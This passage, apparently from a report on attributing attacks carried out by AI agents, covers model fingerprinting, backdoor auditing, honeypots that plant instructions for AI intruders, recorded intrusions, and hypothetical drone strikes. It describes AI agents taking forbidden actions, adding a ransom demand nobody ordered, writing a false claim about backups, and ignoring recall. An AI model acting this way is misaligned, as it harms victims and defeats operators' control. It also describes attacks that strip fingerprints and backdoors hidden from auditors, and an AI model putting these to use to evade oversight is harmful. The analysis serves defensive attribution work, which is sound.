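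The researchers tested the method on more than 600 public models. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the descent relationships it identified were correct. These figures depend heavily on the controls. With only four controls drawn at random from the researchers' more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the identified relationships were correct. The models were small by current standards, with at most 4 billion weights.

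*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by looking for shared mistakes, much as scholars use shared variants to work out which manuscript was copied from which. Its software picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent model gets wrong, consistently and by a clear margin, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. It then counts how often the suspected descendant makes the same mistakes. On 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, this detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones.

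At the same 1% false-alarm rate, Nikolić and colleagues' method detected only 19.4% of the related pairs. Much of the difference arose because Zhang and colleagues put many of the questions to the parent as plain text and to the suspect in chat format. When everything was in plain text, the best of the older methods reached 81.6%, against 89.8% for *Stemma*. An error rate measured in one set-up can evidently be far off in another, and the victim of an attack will seldom be working in the researchers' set-up.

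A model's exact parent is harder to identify than its family. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) tested software that picks a model's parent from a list of up to 19 candidates, using 22 models with documented parents. The software slightly rewords or reformats a multiple-choice question and records how the model's probabilities for the four answers shift. Related models shift in similar directions. The software ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases, while LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues did not design for this purpose, did so in 5. However, the list always included the true parent, and an investigator's list might not.

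All these results come from models whose makers were not trying to fool the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that an evader who knew where their questions came from could retrain a model to answer such questions differently. They advise against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution.

One test of whether a suspect model was derived from a known parent has a false-alarm rate that can be calculated mathematically, without relying on a benchmark. Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, and a model retains data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the suspect's predictions correlate with the order of the parent's training data. An unrelated model's predictions would match that random order only by chance.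 In tests on over 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a match by chance was at most about one in a hundred million for all but six. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had noticeably damaged the model.

The same test indicated that a popular research model's makers had trained it on a different version of the data from the one named in its documentation. The test may therefore be able to detect a false account of a model's origins. But only someone who knows the order of the training data can run it, and if an army trained the model itself, the party with that knowledge is the suspect.

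### Marks that developers plant and marks that occur naturally

Some developers mark their models so that they can identify stolen copies. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method called Instructional Fingerprinting, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to give a set reply to a secret prompt. To test whether a suspect model is a copy, an investigator sends it the prompt and checks for the reply.

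Such marks seem to survive ordinary changes to a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its marks still worked after *quantization*, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, and that most survived fine-tuning on two other datasets. They hold up much less well against someone trying to remove them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks a malicious host could use, which completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. An army running a stolen model would have good reason to use such attacks.

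A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text as its model chooses words. It could help identify a model that an attacker rents, although a short command offers few word choices in which to hide a pattern. An operator that runs its own copy controls how the model chooses words, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note, and can leave the watermark out.

Other identifying marks occur without anyone planting them, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes one. A modern language model computes a score for every possible next word, and its final layers force these scores onto the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the weights. If the scores behind an output lie on a model's ellipse, that model almost certainly produced it. This signature is much harder to fake than a style of writing. Checking it requires the scores,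 and a recovered command contains only the words, but an investigator could use the signature if the harness logged the scores.

### When only commands, code and messages remain

Most victims of an intrusion will have to identify the model from what it wrote. The encouraging results come from experiments with only a few candidate models. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models write 32,000 C programs and trained software to recognise which model had written each one. It was right 95.4% of the time among five leading models, and 97.56% of the time when it only had to tell GPT-4.1 from its close relative GPT-4o.

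For prose, *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an experiment in which software identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chat systems had written a text. Shuffling the words lowered the accuracy to 88.9%, and using the formatting marks alone gave 73.1%. The software evidently relied heavily on vocabulary and layout. Both are easy to change, and an agent's commands have little of either.

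The obvious way to disguise a model's output is to rewrite it. Bisztray and colleagues cite work in which deliberate edits misled two systems for recognising human programmers in 99% of attempts. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists rewriting, changed instructions and changed settings among the things that disrupt attribution from output alone. It also cites a study in which software could still tell the GPT, Claude and Gemini families apart after rewriting and translation. Identifying the family may therefore be the realistic aim. *AICD Bench* (2026) also argues for this, because individual models are becoming too numerous to tell apart.

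A government that needs a quick answer might show the malware to a chatbot and ask who wrote it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested how well models do this by naming two authors and asking which of two solutions one of them had written. Grok-Code-Fast-1 distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5's code from DeepSeek-V3's 81.6% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution scored 89.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same solution on 90% of the items whether it was asked which one Claude had written or which one DeepSeek had written.

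An intrusion can leave a victim with thousands of samples from the same source, an advantage over these experiments. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) treats attribution as testing whether most of a set of code samples came from one particular model. Because this allows for some samples from elsewhere, it suits an attack in which one agent uses several models.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also have a version of their training-order test that works on text alone. The developer repeats the last part of its training run with the data in a different order, then checks whether the recovered text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With tiny models that wrote children's stories, 320 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) were enough to give a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. With a model of 7 billion weights,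 640 tokens typically gave a similar result, but it varied widely between samples. Fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used defeated the test.

A version that needs no retraining takes less compute but far more text. With 640,000 tokens, chance alone would produce its typical result three times in ten, and it became reasonably convincing only at 1.28 million. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered would come to about 530,000 tokens if they averaged 30 tokens each.

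An AI agent's browsing may reveal more about which model it runs on than its writing does. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used an ordinary script in web pages to record what agents did there, and identified the model with a score of up to 96% (an average of accuracy measures across the 14 models tested). Any victim that runs a website could collect such records without the agent noticing. But the identification software must be trained on labelled examples of each combination of model and harness, so it too would fail on a model that no outsider had seen.

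| Method | What the investigator needs | Can it work on commands, code and messages alone? |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Replies to eight chosen questions | No, unless the agent answers questions planted in its path |
| Descent tests (Nikolić and colleagues, *Stemma*) | Replies to 40 or more prompts, and the alleged parent | No |
| Parentage test (Zeng and colleagues) | Probabilities for the four answers, and a list of candidates | No |
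| Planted fingerprint | The developer's secret prompt, and replies | No |
| Ellipse signature | The scores behind the output | No |
| Code and text style | Samples from every candidate model | Yes, if the true author is among the candidates |
| Training-order test on text | The developer's training records | Yes, with the developer's help |

### What a match is worth

Suppose a laboratory test identifies the right model 95% of the time and falsely matches an unrelated model 1% of the time. Before running it, the analyst estimates a 1 in 50 chance that a particular model carried out the attack. A positive result raises that probability to about 66%, not 95% or 99%, because the model was unlikely to be the right one before the test.

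In 5,000 hypothetical investigations like this, the suspected model carried out the attack in 100, and the test flags 95 of those. It also wrongly flags 49 of the other 4,900. Of the 144 positive results, 95 are correct, or about 66%. The odds rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 49 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 95 become 95 to 49.

Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise the figure from 66% to 95%, whereas a test that never missed the right model would raise it only to 67%. *Stemma*'s 1% rate is based on about seven false alarms among 672 pairs of unrelated models. Showing that a rate is as low as 0.1% would take several thousand comparisons with unrelated models, under conditions like those of the attack.

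The test is better at ruling out a suspected model than at confirming it. If the test doesn't flag the model, the probability that it was the one used falls from 2% to about 0.1%, provided nobody has disguised it.

The risk of a false match grows when analysts have no suspect and test every model they can think of. With 49 uninvolved models on the list, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%, assuming the errors are independent. If the true model is not on the list, as in July, any match is wrong. Repeating the same test on the same material helps little, because it will probably produce the same error. A match on code style that agreed with a separate match on browsing behaviour would be much stronger evidence.

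### Why the model's name is not the operator's name

Identifying the model is stronger evidence of who operated it when fewer others could have been running it. In the depot case, suppose that before the neighbour admits anything, the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that its army was the operator. The victim then proves that the aircraft used a certain open-weight model. Suppose the neighbour would have chosen that model with probability 0.3, and another attacker would have chosen it with probability 0.2, since it is popular. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the probability that the neighbour was the operator rises from 20% to 27%.

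If the neighbour's army had developed the model and kept it secret, the second figure, the chance that another attacker would use the model, might be 0.003. The ratio would then be 100 and the probability 96%. But this figure depends on nobody else having a copy. If theft or a leak raises it to 0.03, the ratio drops to 10 and the probability to 71%. The victim would need to know how well the army guards its weights, and cannot learn that from a fingerprint.

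Rented models fall somewhere in between. A provider may know which account sent the instructions, but that account may belong to a reseller whose customers the provider has never dealt with. Identifying the model is still useful because the victim then knows which provider to ask.

The nationality of a model's developer, like that of a chip's maker, is a poor guide to who operated the system. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the victim ran a Chinese open-weight model, and the attackers' models were American. Nikolić and colleagues mention a report that somebody had used Meta's Llama 3.1 for military operations in breach of its licence, which is little evidence that Meta was involved. An attacker that wanted to frame another country could download one of that country's models for free.

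### Could the attack have been built in?

Once the neighbour admits ownership, the model's identity matters mainly for establishing whether the strike was directed. If the victim has recovered the weights from an aircraft's storage and traced them to an open-weight parent, it can compare the two models to see how the army's training changed the model's behaviour. It would look for signs that somebody had trained the system to attack under particular conditions, which would make the strike a directed act even if nobody sent an order that night.

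*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment on finding hidden aims, in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue an aim it would not disclose. The model sought to please the automated graders that developers use in training, including in ways users would not want. To produce this behavior, the researchers trained it on invented documents about the graders' preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of those preferences. The model went on to exploit others that it had only read about.

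Four teams that did not know the model's aim then had three days to find it. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model in unusual ways, and using software that picks out the concepts active inside it. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not find the aim.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. It reported in July 2025 that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. A victim with only days to decide could put many agents to work immediately and in parallel.

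Unlike either group of teams, the depot's owners would have the weights but not the training data. One experiment with a single planted objective can't show how much the missing data would hinder them. The planted objective also affected many of the model's ordinary answers, which gave the teams many chances to notice it. A system trained to attack only near one set of coordinates might behave normally everywhere else.

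A *backdoor* is a planted response to a particular input, and the input that sets it off is called a *trigger*. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical inspection can detect some backdoors. They gave two ways to build such backdoors in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as "truck" and "missile launcher".

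One of them uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The planter modifies the classifier to check each input for a hidden valid signature. If there is one, the classifier gives whatever answer the planter wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the key, an auditor could test inputs for years and never find one that triggers the backdoor. The method works on any classifier, but an auditor who could read the program might notice the added check.

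The other construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to some simple training methods that begin by drawing a large set of random numbers. The planter draws numbers that look random but conceal a pattern, then trains the model as normal on clean data. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

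This theorem rests on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. The version in which the backdoor stays hidden from someone holding the weights applies to particular simple training methods, not to the way developers train large language models. The theorem does not show that an army could put such a backdoor in an AI pilot today. It does rule out an auditing method that is guaranteed to work on every model, so an auditor who finds no backdoor can never conclude from the method alone that none exists.

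A backdoor's trigger still has to reach the aircraft, so it may be among that night's inputs if the memory preserved them. Investigators could rerun the captured model on those inputs, then change small details and run it again, which would be a better use of the weights than searching blindly for triggers. A backdoor that depends on a digital signature should stop working when anything the signature covers changes, whereas a system that had mistaken a depot for a missile launcher would probably keep making the mistake.

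A clean audit should reassure the victim less if it thinks the neighbour is skilled at hiding backdoors. Suppose the chance of a built-in attack is 50% before the audit, and auditors catch a clumsy backdoor three times in four and never raise a false alarm. If the neighbour is only capable of planting a clumsy backdoor, a clean result lowers the chance to 20%. If there is an even chance that the neighbour knows how to hide a backdoor completely, a clean result lowers it only to 38%.

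Even if the weights contained no backdoors, the neighbour could still have ordered the attack. A commander can type the order into the harness or send it by radio without changing the weights. A clean audit is therefore evidence only about whether somebody had trained the system to attack.

If the auditors did find a trigger, they would have to work out who put it there. An army that downloads an open-weight model may also download a backdoor that someone else planted, and the descent tests would help investigators find the parent model. If the parent reacts to the same trigger, the army may not have known about it. If only the army's version reacts, suspicion falls on whoever did the later training. The trigger's content would also be evidence, since a foreign saboteur would be unlikely to know the coordinates of the depot's fuel tanks but might well choose a date.

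## Behaviour and operational patterns

A victim that cannot read the attacker's memory, transcript or weights can still study what the attacker did. That behaviour is relevant to two of the victim's four questions, whether the attacker was an AI agent and whether somebody directed the act. These questions need separate treatment because an agent may behave the same way whether it is following an order or has misread one.

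### Telling an agent from a script or a person

An intruder in a computer may be a person at a keyboard, an AI agent, or a script that runs prewritten commands. A script is fast but cannot understand a message its authors did not foresee, while a person can understand the message but takes several seconds to read it and type a reply. An agent can understand the message and reply quickly, and Reworr and Volkov (2024) based an early detection method on that combination in *LLM Agent Honeypot*.

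Two researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies hacking by AI systems, put decoy servers on the internet at ten addresses in various countries. They hid messages for AI models in the login screens, the files and the replies to common commands. One message posed as a note from the agent's own user and asked it to run an odd command before going on with its task. Another offered a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. An intruder that obeyed was probably not a script. The researchers then timed its replies. Their test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to have read the message. Most ordinary scripts were just as quick, so a fast reply could only rule out a person.

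Over about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had followed the planted text. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project at a slightly earlier stage, reported seven intruders that had passed only the planted-text test and one that had passed both tests. By June 2026 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 14 possible agents and 3 confirmed ones among 16.6 million interactions.

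If one ordinary interaction in a million set off the planted-text test by accident, these false positives would account for all eight cases. The real rate is probably much lower, because an intruder is unlikely to answer a question about a president by accident, but nobody can measure it from eight cases.

The method also misses any agent that ignores the planted text, and newer models often do. *Say Shibboleth* reports that planted instructions are generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately reveal the decoy to the agent. It proposes asking for information as part of a plausible procedure instead. For example, a decoy service might release a password only to a client that names the AI model it runs on and gives a written reason for its request. In the researchers' own trial attacks, agents gave some model name in 95% of runs. About a third of the runs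 included at least one false name, but even a false name helps to show that the intruder is an agent, since a script would be unlikely to invent one. The traps also identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using only what reached the defender's servers.

Decoy websites that use a language model to write their replies can give defenders more behaviour to study, because attacking agents stay on them for longer. *Honeyval* (2026) found that these decoys kept agents busy for about 2.6 times as long as simple rule-based decoys did, and that the agents recognised them less often.

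### Three intrusions that Sysdig recorded

Between late May and early July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig published accounts of three intrusions that it attributed to AI agents. In two of them, the intruder acted on planted text. For the other, which took place on 10 May, Sysdig based its conclusion only on the intruder's commands.

Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes how the intruder of 10 May got in through marimo, a programming tool running on an exposed server. It took cloud credentials from that server, used them to fetch the key to a gateway machine, and from there copied an internal database. The work on the gateway took 113 seconds. Clark accepts that speed and parallel connections prove little, since sophisticated scripts have both, and asks instead whether somebody had composed the commands beforehand. Four signs suggested otherwise:

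- The intruder copied a set of database tables that matched no release of the application they resembled.
- A stray comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands suited a program that would read the results, with separators between them and limits on their length.
- The intruder used passwords and file names that it had found moments earlier.

These signs are good evidence against a script but weaker evidence against a person using an AI assistant. Clark treats the choice of tables as a model's guess from general knowledge, but the intruder had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the names there. Clark also argues that no person could have worked through six internet addresses at a "sub-second" pace. But the commands with published times are 8 to 22 seconds apart, and the relay service the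 intruder used would probably spread anybody's connections over several addresses.

Clark's timeline also contains a 48-minute gap between the end of the session on the first server and the first use of the stolen credentials. The whole attack took about 69 minutes, although the summary says "under one hour". Morin (2026), who also works at Sysdig, writes in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* that human decisions leave noticeable breaks in an attack and that an agent does not pause. An agent can sit idle for technical reasons, but a person may have spent the gap looking over the credentials and deciding to go on. In that case, an agent did the work on the gateway and a person directed it.

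Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, reports better evidence from the intruder of 29 May, which read planted text in an error message and then sent a request to the address mentioned there. The intruder's software also echoed an instruction that would have been invisible to a person watching a terminal. The echo rules out somebody typing by hand but not a script, and a program that follows every link it finds might also have sent the request. Palisade's question about the president is a stricter test, because the intruder has to understand it.

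The clearest example of recovery from errors comes from JADEPUFFER, Sysdig's name for the intruder in a ransomware attack (Clark, 2026). The intruder created an administrator account but could not log in, probably because a missing program had left the stored password blank. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account, produced the password by another method and recreated the account. Later, when a link between two databases blocked a deletion, its next command switched off the check that enforced the link.

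A script is unlikely to have contained the right fallback for each of several unrelated failures. JADEPUFFER also acted on planted text in sessions weeks apart, and its code was full of comments giving reasons for each step. An AI agent is by far the most likely explanation for all of this. However, the public account comes from Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks.

Comments and formatting are easy to fake. A state that wanted to blame software could tell its hackers to write chatty comments. Morin asks how soon attackers will forge a related trace, the wording that leaks from their prompts into the attack code that models write for them. Answering unexpected questions sensibly within two seconds is harder without a model, although a state could use one.

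The victim of an air attack can run a similar test, though it has no commands to read. Jamming the radio link should disrupt an aircraft that a pilot is steering, unless a fibre-optic cable connects the two. An aircraft flying to fixed coordinates would keep going and ignore a decoy vehicle that drove across its path. If the aircraft kept going despite the jamming and turned to follow the decoy, software was probably choosing its target.

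### From conduct to an order

Morin says that in the JADEPUFFER attack, a human pointed the AI at a target and the AI did the rest. If so, a human directed the attack even though the agent carried it out alone. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so the human's role is inferred, though likely.

Clark argues that intent has become easier to read because agents explain themselves in their code. One of JADEPUFFER's comments, written before a round of deletions, called the databases "High-ROI" and claimed their data was already backed up to another server. Sysdig found no evidence of such a backup. Even an accurate comment would give only the agent's reason for its next step and would not identify who set the goal.

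Suppose twenty drones belonging to one state's army cross a border at two in the morning. Twelve destroy an air-defence radar and the other eight explode in an empty field 9 km away. The army admits the drones are its own, and both sides agree software was flying them. The army says they were on patrol and nobody ordered an attack.

The table lists what the victim should expect to find if the strike was directed, and under each of three explanations in which it was not. An "aim of the system's own" is a goal that training produced by accident, such as self-protection.

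| Sign | Directed strike | Malfunction | Misread task | Aim of the system's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Sites that the state's planners would want destroyed | Whatever lay where the fault took the drones | Anything that fits the wording of the task | Whatever threatens or obstructs the system |
| Timing | Just before a move that the strike would help | Any night with a patrol | When something nearby first matched the task | When supervision was weakest |
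| Human-run forces | In position beforehand | Taken by surprise | In position only if they were on the same exercise | Taken by surprise, or misled by the system's messages |
| Use of the gap in radar cover | Quick and prepared | None | The drones carry on with the task, for example by filming the damage | The drones use it to go further or to avoid recall |
| After the victim tells the operator | The drones stop if the aim is met | They stop if the link works | They stop once somebody corrects the task | They acknowledge the recall and carry on |
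| After a warning | The next site on the plan | The same fault in the same conditions | The same kind of target, until somebody rewrites the task | A way round the new restriction |

Real evidence will seldom fit a single column, and several of the signs lose much of their force on a closer look.

### Targets and timing

The radar looks like a planner's choice because its loss opens a route for other aircraft. The strength of this evidence depends on which innocent explanation it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that the drones could have reached ten military sites and that a planner would have chosen the radar with probability 0.6. A malfunction that hit one of the ten at random would have hit the radar with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 6. But a system that was told to find radars, and took that to mean destroying them, might have hit it with probability 0.9. If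 the two innocent explanations are equally likely, an undirected strike would have hit the radar with probability 0.5, and the ratio falls to 1.2.

The victim can narrow down the possible explanations because it knows where its other radars were and whether they were transmitting. If the drones flew past two working radars before hitting the one that covers a useful route, a misread instruction about radars is a poor explanation.

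The strike on the empty field may have been planned, although the lack of a target there seems to count against it. The victim should check its own records of what used to stand in the field. If it parked a missile launcher there last spring, the drones were probably using an out-of-date list of military sites. Somebody prepared that list, although perhaps for a future war and not for that night. If a navigation fault was responsible, moving both impact points by the same distance in the same direction might, for example, place them on two targets at the army's own practice range. The state may also have sent eight cheap drones to the field so that the strike would look like an accident.

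The timing of a strike is easy to overrate as evidence of intent, because armies fly more patrols when relations are bad, which makes accidents more likely then too. Suppose there were five weeks of border crisis that year, the strike came during one of them, and a planner would choose a crisis with probability 0.8. If an accident were equally likely in any week, it would fall in a crisis about 10% of the time, so the timing would be about 8 times as likely for a planned strike as for an accident. If half of the year's patrols took place in those five weeks, an accident would fall in one of them half the time, and the ratio would be only 1.6. The victim's radar recordings may show how many patrols there were.

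The timing would be stronger evidence if the backup radar was out of service for only an hour and the strike came within it, because chance would then be a poor explanation. The victim would still have to ask whether the army's software had access to intelligence reports that mentioned the repair, since the system could have used that information without anyone telling it to. The time of night reveals little, because software does not keep the working hours that have helped analysts locate human hackers.

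### Other forces and the use of the gap

Coordination among the drones is weak evidence of an order, since OpenAI's agents organised themselves without one. Coordination with people is much stronger evidence. If piloted aircraft flew through the gap in radar cover ten minutes after the strike, their crews must have had a plan that depended on the strike. Using invented figures again, this might happen after 30% of directed strikes and 0.5% of undirected ones. That ratio of 60 would raise the probability of an order from 50% to 98%. If no aircraft came, the ratio would be 0.7 and the probability would fall only to 41%, because many directed strikes have no such follow-up.

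The order of events helps distinguish a planned attack from an accident. An army that has just caused an accident will also put its forces on alert, recall crews and move air defences, because it expects retaliation. Signs of planning would appear before the explosions, such as jammers switched on along the route, civil flights diverted, or the army's own air-defence crews told to hold fire. Joint exercises complicate this, since tanks and jammers would already be in the field when a system mistook the exercise for a real attack. The victim should then look for movements that only made sense if the radar was about to go down.

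Using the gap quickly requires preparation, but later use may be opportunism. If the neighbour's aircraft start flying through the gap three days after the strike, the government may be exploiting its own accident. That would still be hostile, but it would add little to the evidence that somebody ordered the strike.

In a computer intrusion, an attacker's use of what it gains may not fit the supposed motive. JADEPUFFER encrypted 1,342 configuration records and demanded payment, but it never saved the key, so paying could not have recovered the data. The payment address in its note is an example from Bitcoin's technical documentation. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark could not tell whether the operator supplied the address or the model reproduced it from its training data. The operator may have ordered an extortion that the agent bungled. Or the operator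 may have directed only the break-in, with a vaguer instruction such as to find something valuable, and the agent added the ransom demand itself.

### After the telephone call

Suppose the radar was hit at 02:10, the victim phoned the neighbouring army at 02:15, and the other eight drones came down in the field at 02:20. The army may have ditched them there on purpose, which would explain why the field was empty. An army that had not ordered the attack would do this, but one that had ordered it and wanted to hit only the radar might do the same, so the drones' stopping is only weak evidence of whether the army was responsible.

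The victim may learn more from the speed of the recall. If the army could bring down eight drones within minutes of a telephone call, it had a working link to them, and it has to explain why it did not use that link when all twenty crossed the border. Since it was two in the morning, the reason may be that nobody was watching. If the drones had not stopped, that would be just as ambiguous, because the fault that caused the strike could also have cut the link. The July attack offers no precedent for a recall, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out before OpenAI knew they were there.

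If the drones strike again a month later, the victim learns more about the new strike than about the old one, because by then the army knows what its system can do. Flying the same software unchanged along the same border would come close to knowingly setting it to attack, even if the original strike was an accident. But operators do misjudge warnings, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a test continue two weeks before the July attack.

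The pattern of the strikes would help distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate campaign. A faulty system should repeat its mistake when the same conditions recur, for instance whenever a certain type of radar switches mode. A campaign would be more likely to destroy the radars covering a route one after another. If the army had shown inspectors a software change that should have prevented a repeat, and the drones then attacked by a new method that the change did not cover, the victim would have to consider both that the army had lied and that the system was working around its restrictions.

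### Planning without a planner

Analysts could once treat a long campaign with many well-ordered stages as the work of capable people with a purpose, but Clark writes that such tradecraft now implies a capable model. Morin notes that human attackers seldom carried out the sequence of steps seen on 29 May because it takes considerable expertise, and that an operator can now send an agent to do it. The Hugging Face intrusion also had many stages, but OpenAI had planned none of them.

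Good planning has become weaker evidence that an attack was directed, because undirected attacks by capable agents are now better planned. Suppose that 60% of directed attacks are well planned, and that in the past only 1% of undirected attacks looked well planned. Good planning then had a likelihood ratio of 60 in favour of direction. If 40% of undirected attacks by capable agents now look well planned, and the figure for directed attacks is still 60%, the ratio is 1.5.

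Behaviour can still help identify an operator when it involves something the AI system could not have obtained or done by itself. JADEPUFFER logged in to its main target with the password for the database's highest-level account, and Sysdig did not see it steal that password. If the operator supplied it, a person had chosen the target. But the password's origin is unknown, and OpenAI's agents have found leaked credentials on the public internet without help.

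For the twenty drones, the comparable evidence is the warheads, which someone on the ground had to load. If the army's patrol drones normally carry only cameras, twenty armed ones mean that people prepared for a strike, or at least for the possibility of one. If patrols always fly armed, the warheads are not evidence of such preparation. They would also be weaker evidence if the army let software issue instructions to ground crews, because the crews might then have armed the drones in good faith at the system's request.

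The purpose of the software can also be evidence. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports on an agent designed to run a full cyberattack without human intervention. Somebody who builds and launches such a tool intends it to attack, even if the tool picks its own victims. An army's drones are different. A state can have lawful reasons to own software that attacks radars, so the victim would need to know why that software was running on a patrol.

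## Intercepted communications and AI providers' logs

An order to attack usually passes between people before it reaches a machine, and the victim may have intercepted it. An intercepted conversation is therefore one of the few kinds of evidence that can directly show whether somebody ordered a strike. If the operator rented its model from an AI provider, the provider's logs can be equally good evidence.

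### What an interceptor might hear

In the depot case, the victim's listening stations might have caught staff officers discussing the strike before take-off, or asking for recent pictures of the depot. During the flight, the ground station may have sent the aircraft commands. After the explosions, the neighbour's officers would have discussed what had happened.

Armies normally encrypt the link to an aircraft, so the victim may learn only when the ground station transmitted and how much. A burst of messages just after the aircraft crossed the border might come from an operator guiding the attack or from one trying to call it off.

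Conversations after an attack can reveal more, especially if the speakers are surprised. Suppose the victim hears a duty officer in the patrol unit ask what the aircraft are doing over the border. For illustration, the chance of hearing this might be 0.5 after an undirected strike and 0.1 after a directed one. The second figure isn't zero because the planners may not have told the patrol unit. The likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise the probability of an undirected strike from 50% to 83%. If the neighbour knows that the victim taps this line, it could tell the officer to act surprised. Raising the 0.1 to 0.3 to allow for that lowers the probability to 63%.

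The victim also has to work out what surprised the officer. He may have ordered the strike but be appalled that six soldiers died, because he expected the depot to be empty at night. In two well-documented cases of missiles destroying airliners, the intercepts pointed to a mistake about the target, and neither attack was a malfunction.

### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 (KAL 007), a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Five days later the US ambassador to the United Nations, Jeane Kirkpatrick, played the Security Council a recording of the Soviet pilots' radio reports. Kirkpatrick (1983) told the Council the recording established that the Soviets had decided to shoot down a civilian airliner and then lied about it.

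The recording contained only the pilots' side of the conversation. Kirkpatrick acknowledged that they were answering instructions from ground controllers, which could not be heard on the tape. She found it especially shocking that the pilots never asked what kind of aircraft they were following. But a pilot whose controllers had told him he was chasing a spy plane would have had no more reason to ask than one who knew it was an airliner. Any doubts would likely have come up on the ground, where the recorder could not pick them up.

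The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* reports that American intelligence officials had concluded by 2 September that the Soviets thought, for most or all of the flight, that they were pursuing an American reconnaissance aircraft. President Reagan nevertheless told congressional leaders on 4 September that there was "definite proof" of an intentional attack on a civilian aircraft. It isn't known whether he had seen the intelligence reports. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* traces the officials' view to intercepts by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the United States. The government therefore had better evidence than the tape it played in public.

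Kirkpatrick had said the pilot mentioned no warning shots. But by 11 September, when CBS News' *Face the Nation* (1983) asked a senator about it, the State Department had issued a revised transcript in which the pilot reported firing bursts from his cannon.

The controllers' side of the conversation took almost ten years to emerge. In December 1992 ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, decided to complete an inquiry it had begun in 1983. The United States gave ICAO the NSA's transcript of the pilots' radio traffic. Russia supplied recordings of the pilots talking with their controllers and of the command centres talking with one another. Because different governments had kept these records, the investigators could check them against each other. They also matched the pilot's reports of launching his missiles and destroying the target to the detonation captured by the airliner's own recorders.

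People on the ground had questioned the aircraft's identity more than once. At 17:53 GMT controllers received an order to treat it as a combat target and destroy it if it crossed the border. At 18:08 the pilot could see it but could not tell its type in the dark, and somebody suggested four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft. At 18:17 an air defence officer said it might be a passenger aircraft. Commanders then confirmed the order, saying that an aircraft without lights could not be a passenger plane. On the American recording, the pilot had reported three times that he could see its lights.

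| Point | Kirkpatrick, 6 September 1983 | ICAO inquiry, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about identity | The pilots never raised any | The command centres did |
| Closest approach of the fighter | 2 km or less | Uncertain; command-centre transcripts suggest 4.5–5 km |
| Warning signals | No mention of warning shots | Ground control told the pilot to fire his cannon and flash his lights |
| Radio contact with the airliner | No sign of an attempt | No attempt on any frequency |

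The investigators found that Soviet air defence had assumed the airliner was an RC-135 before ordering its destruction, and had not made exhaustive efforts to resolve its remaining doubts. The Soviet side took the airliner's 2,000-foot climb during the pursuit as an evasive move. ICAO's *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993) declared the inquiry complete on 14 June 1993.

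The Americans correctly concluded from the start that Soviet officers had ordered the attack, and the conversations after the missiles hit support this. Controllers worried that the target was still flying, and commanders told two more fighters to destroy it with cannon fire. An army whose system had attacked by itself would be very unlikely to try to finish off the target. Kirkpatrick's claim was wrong about what the officers believed, which the pilots' radio could not show.

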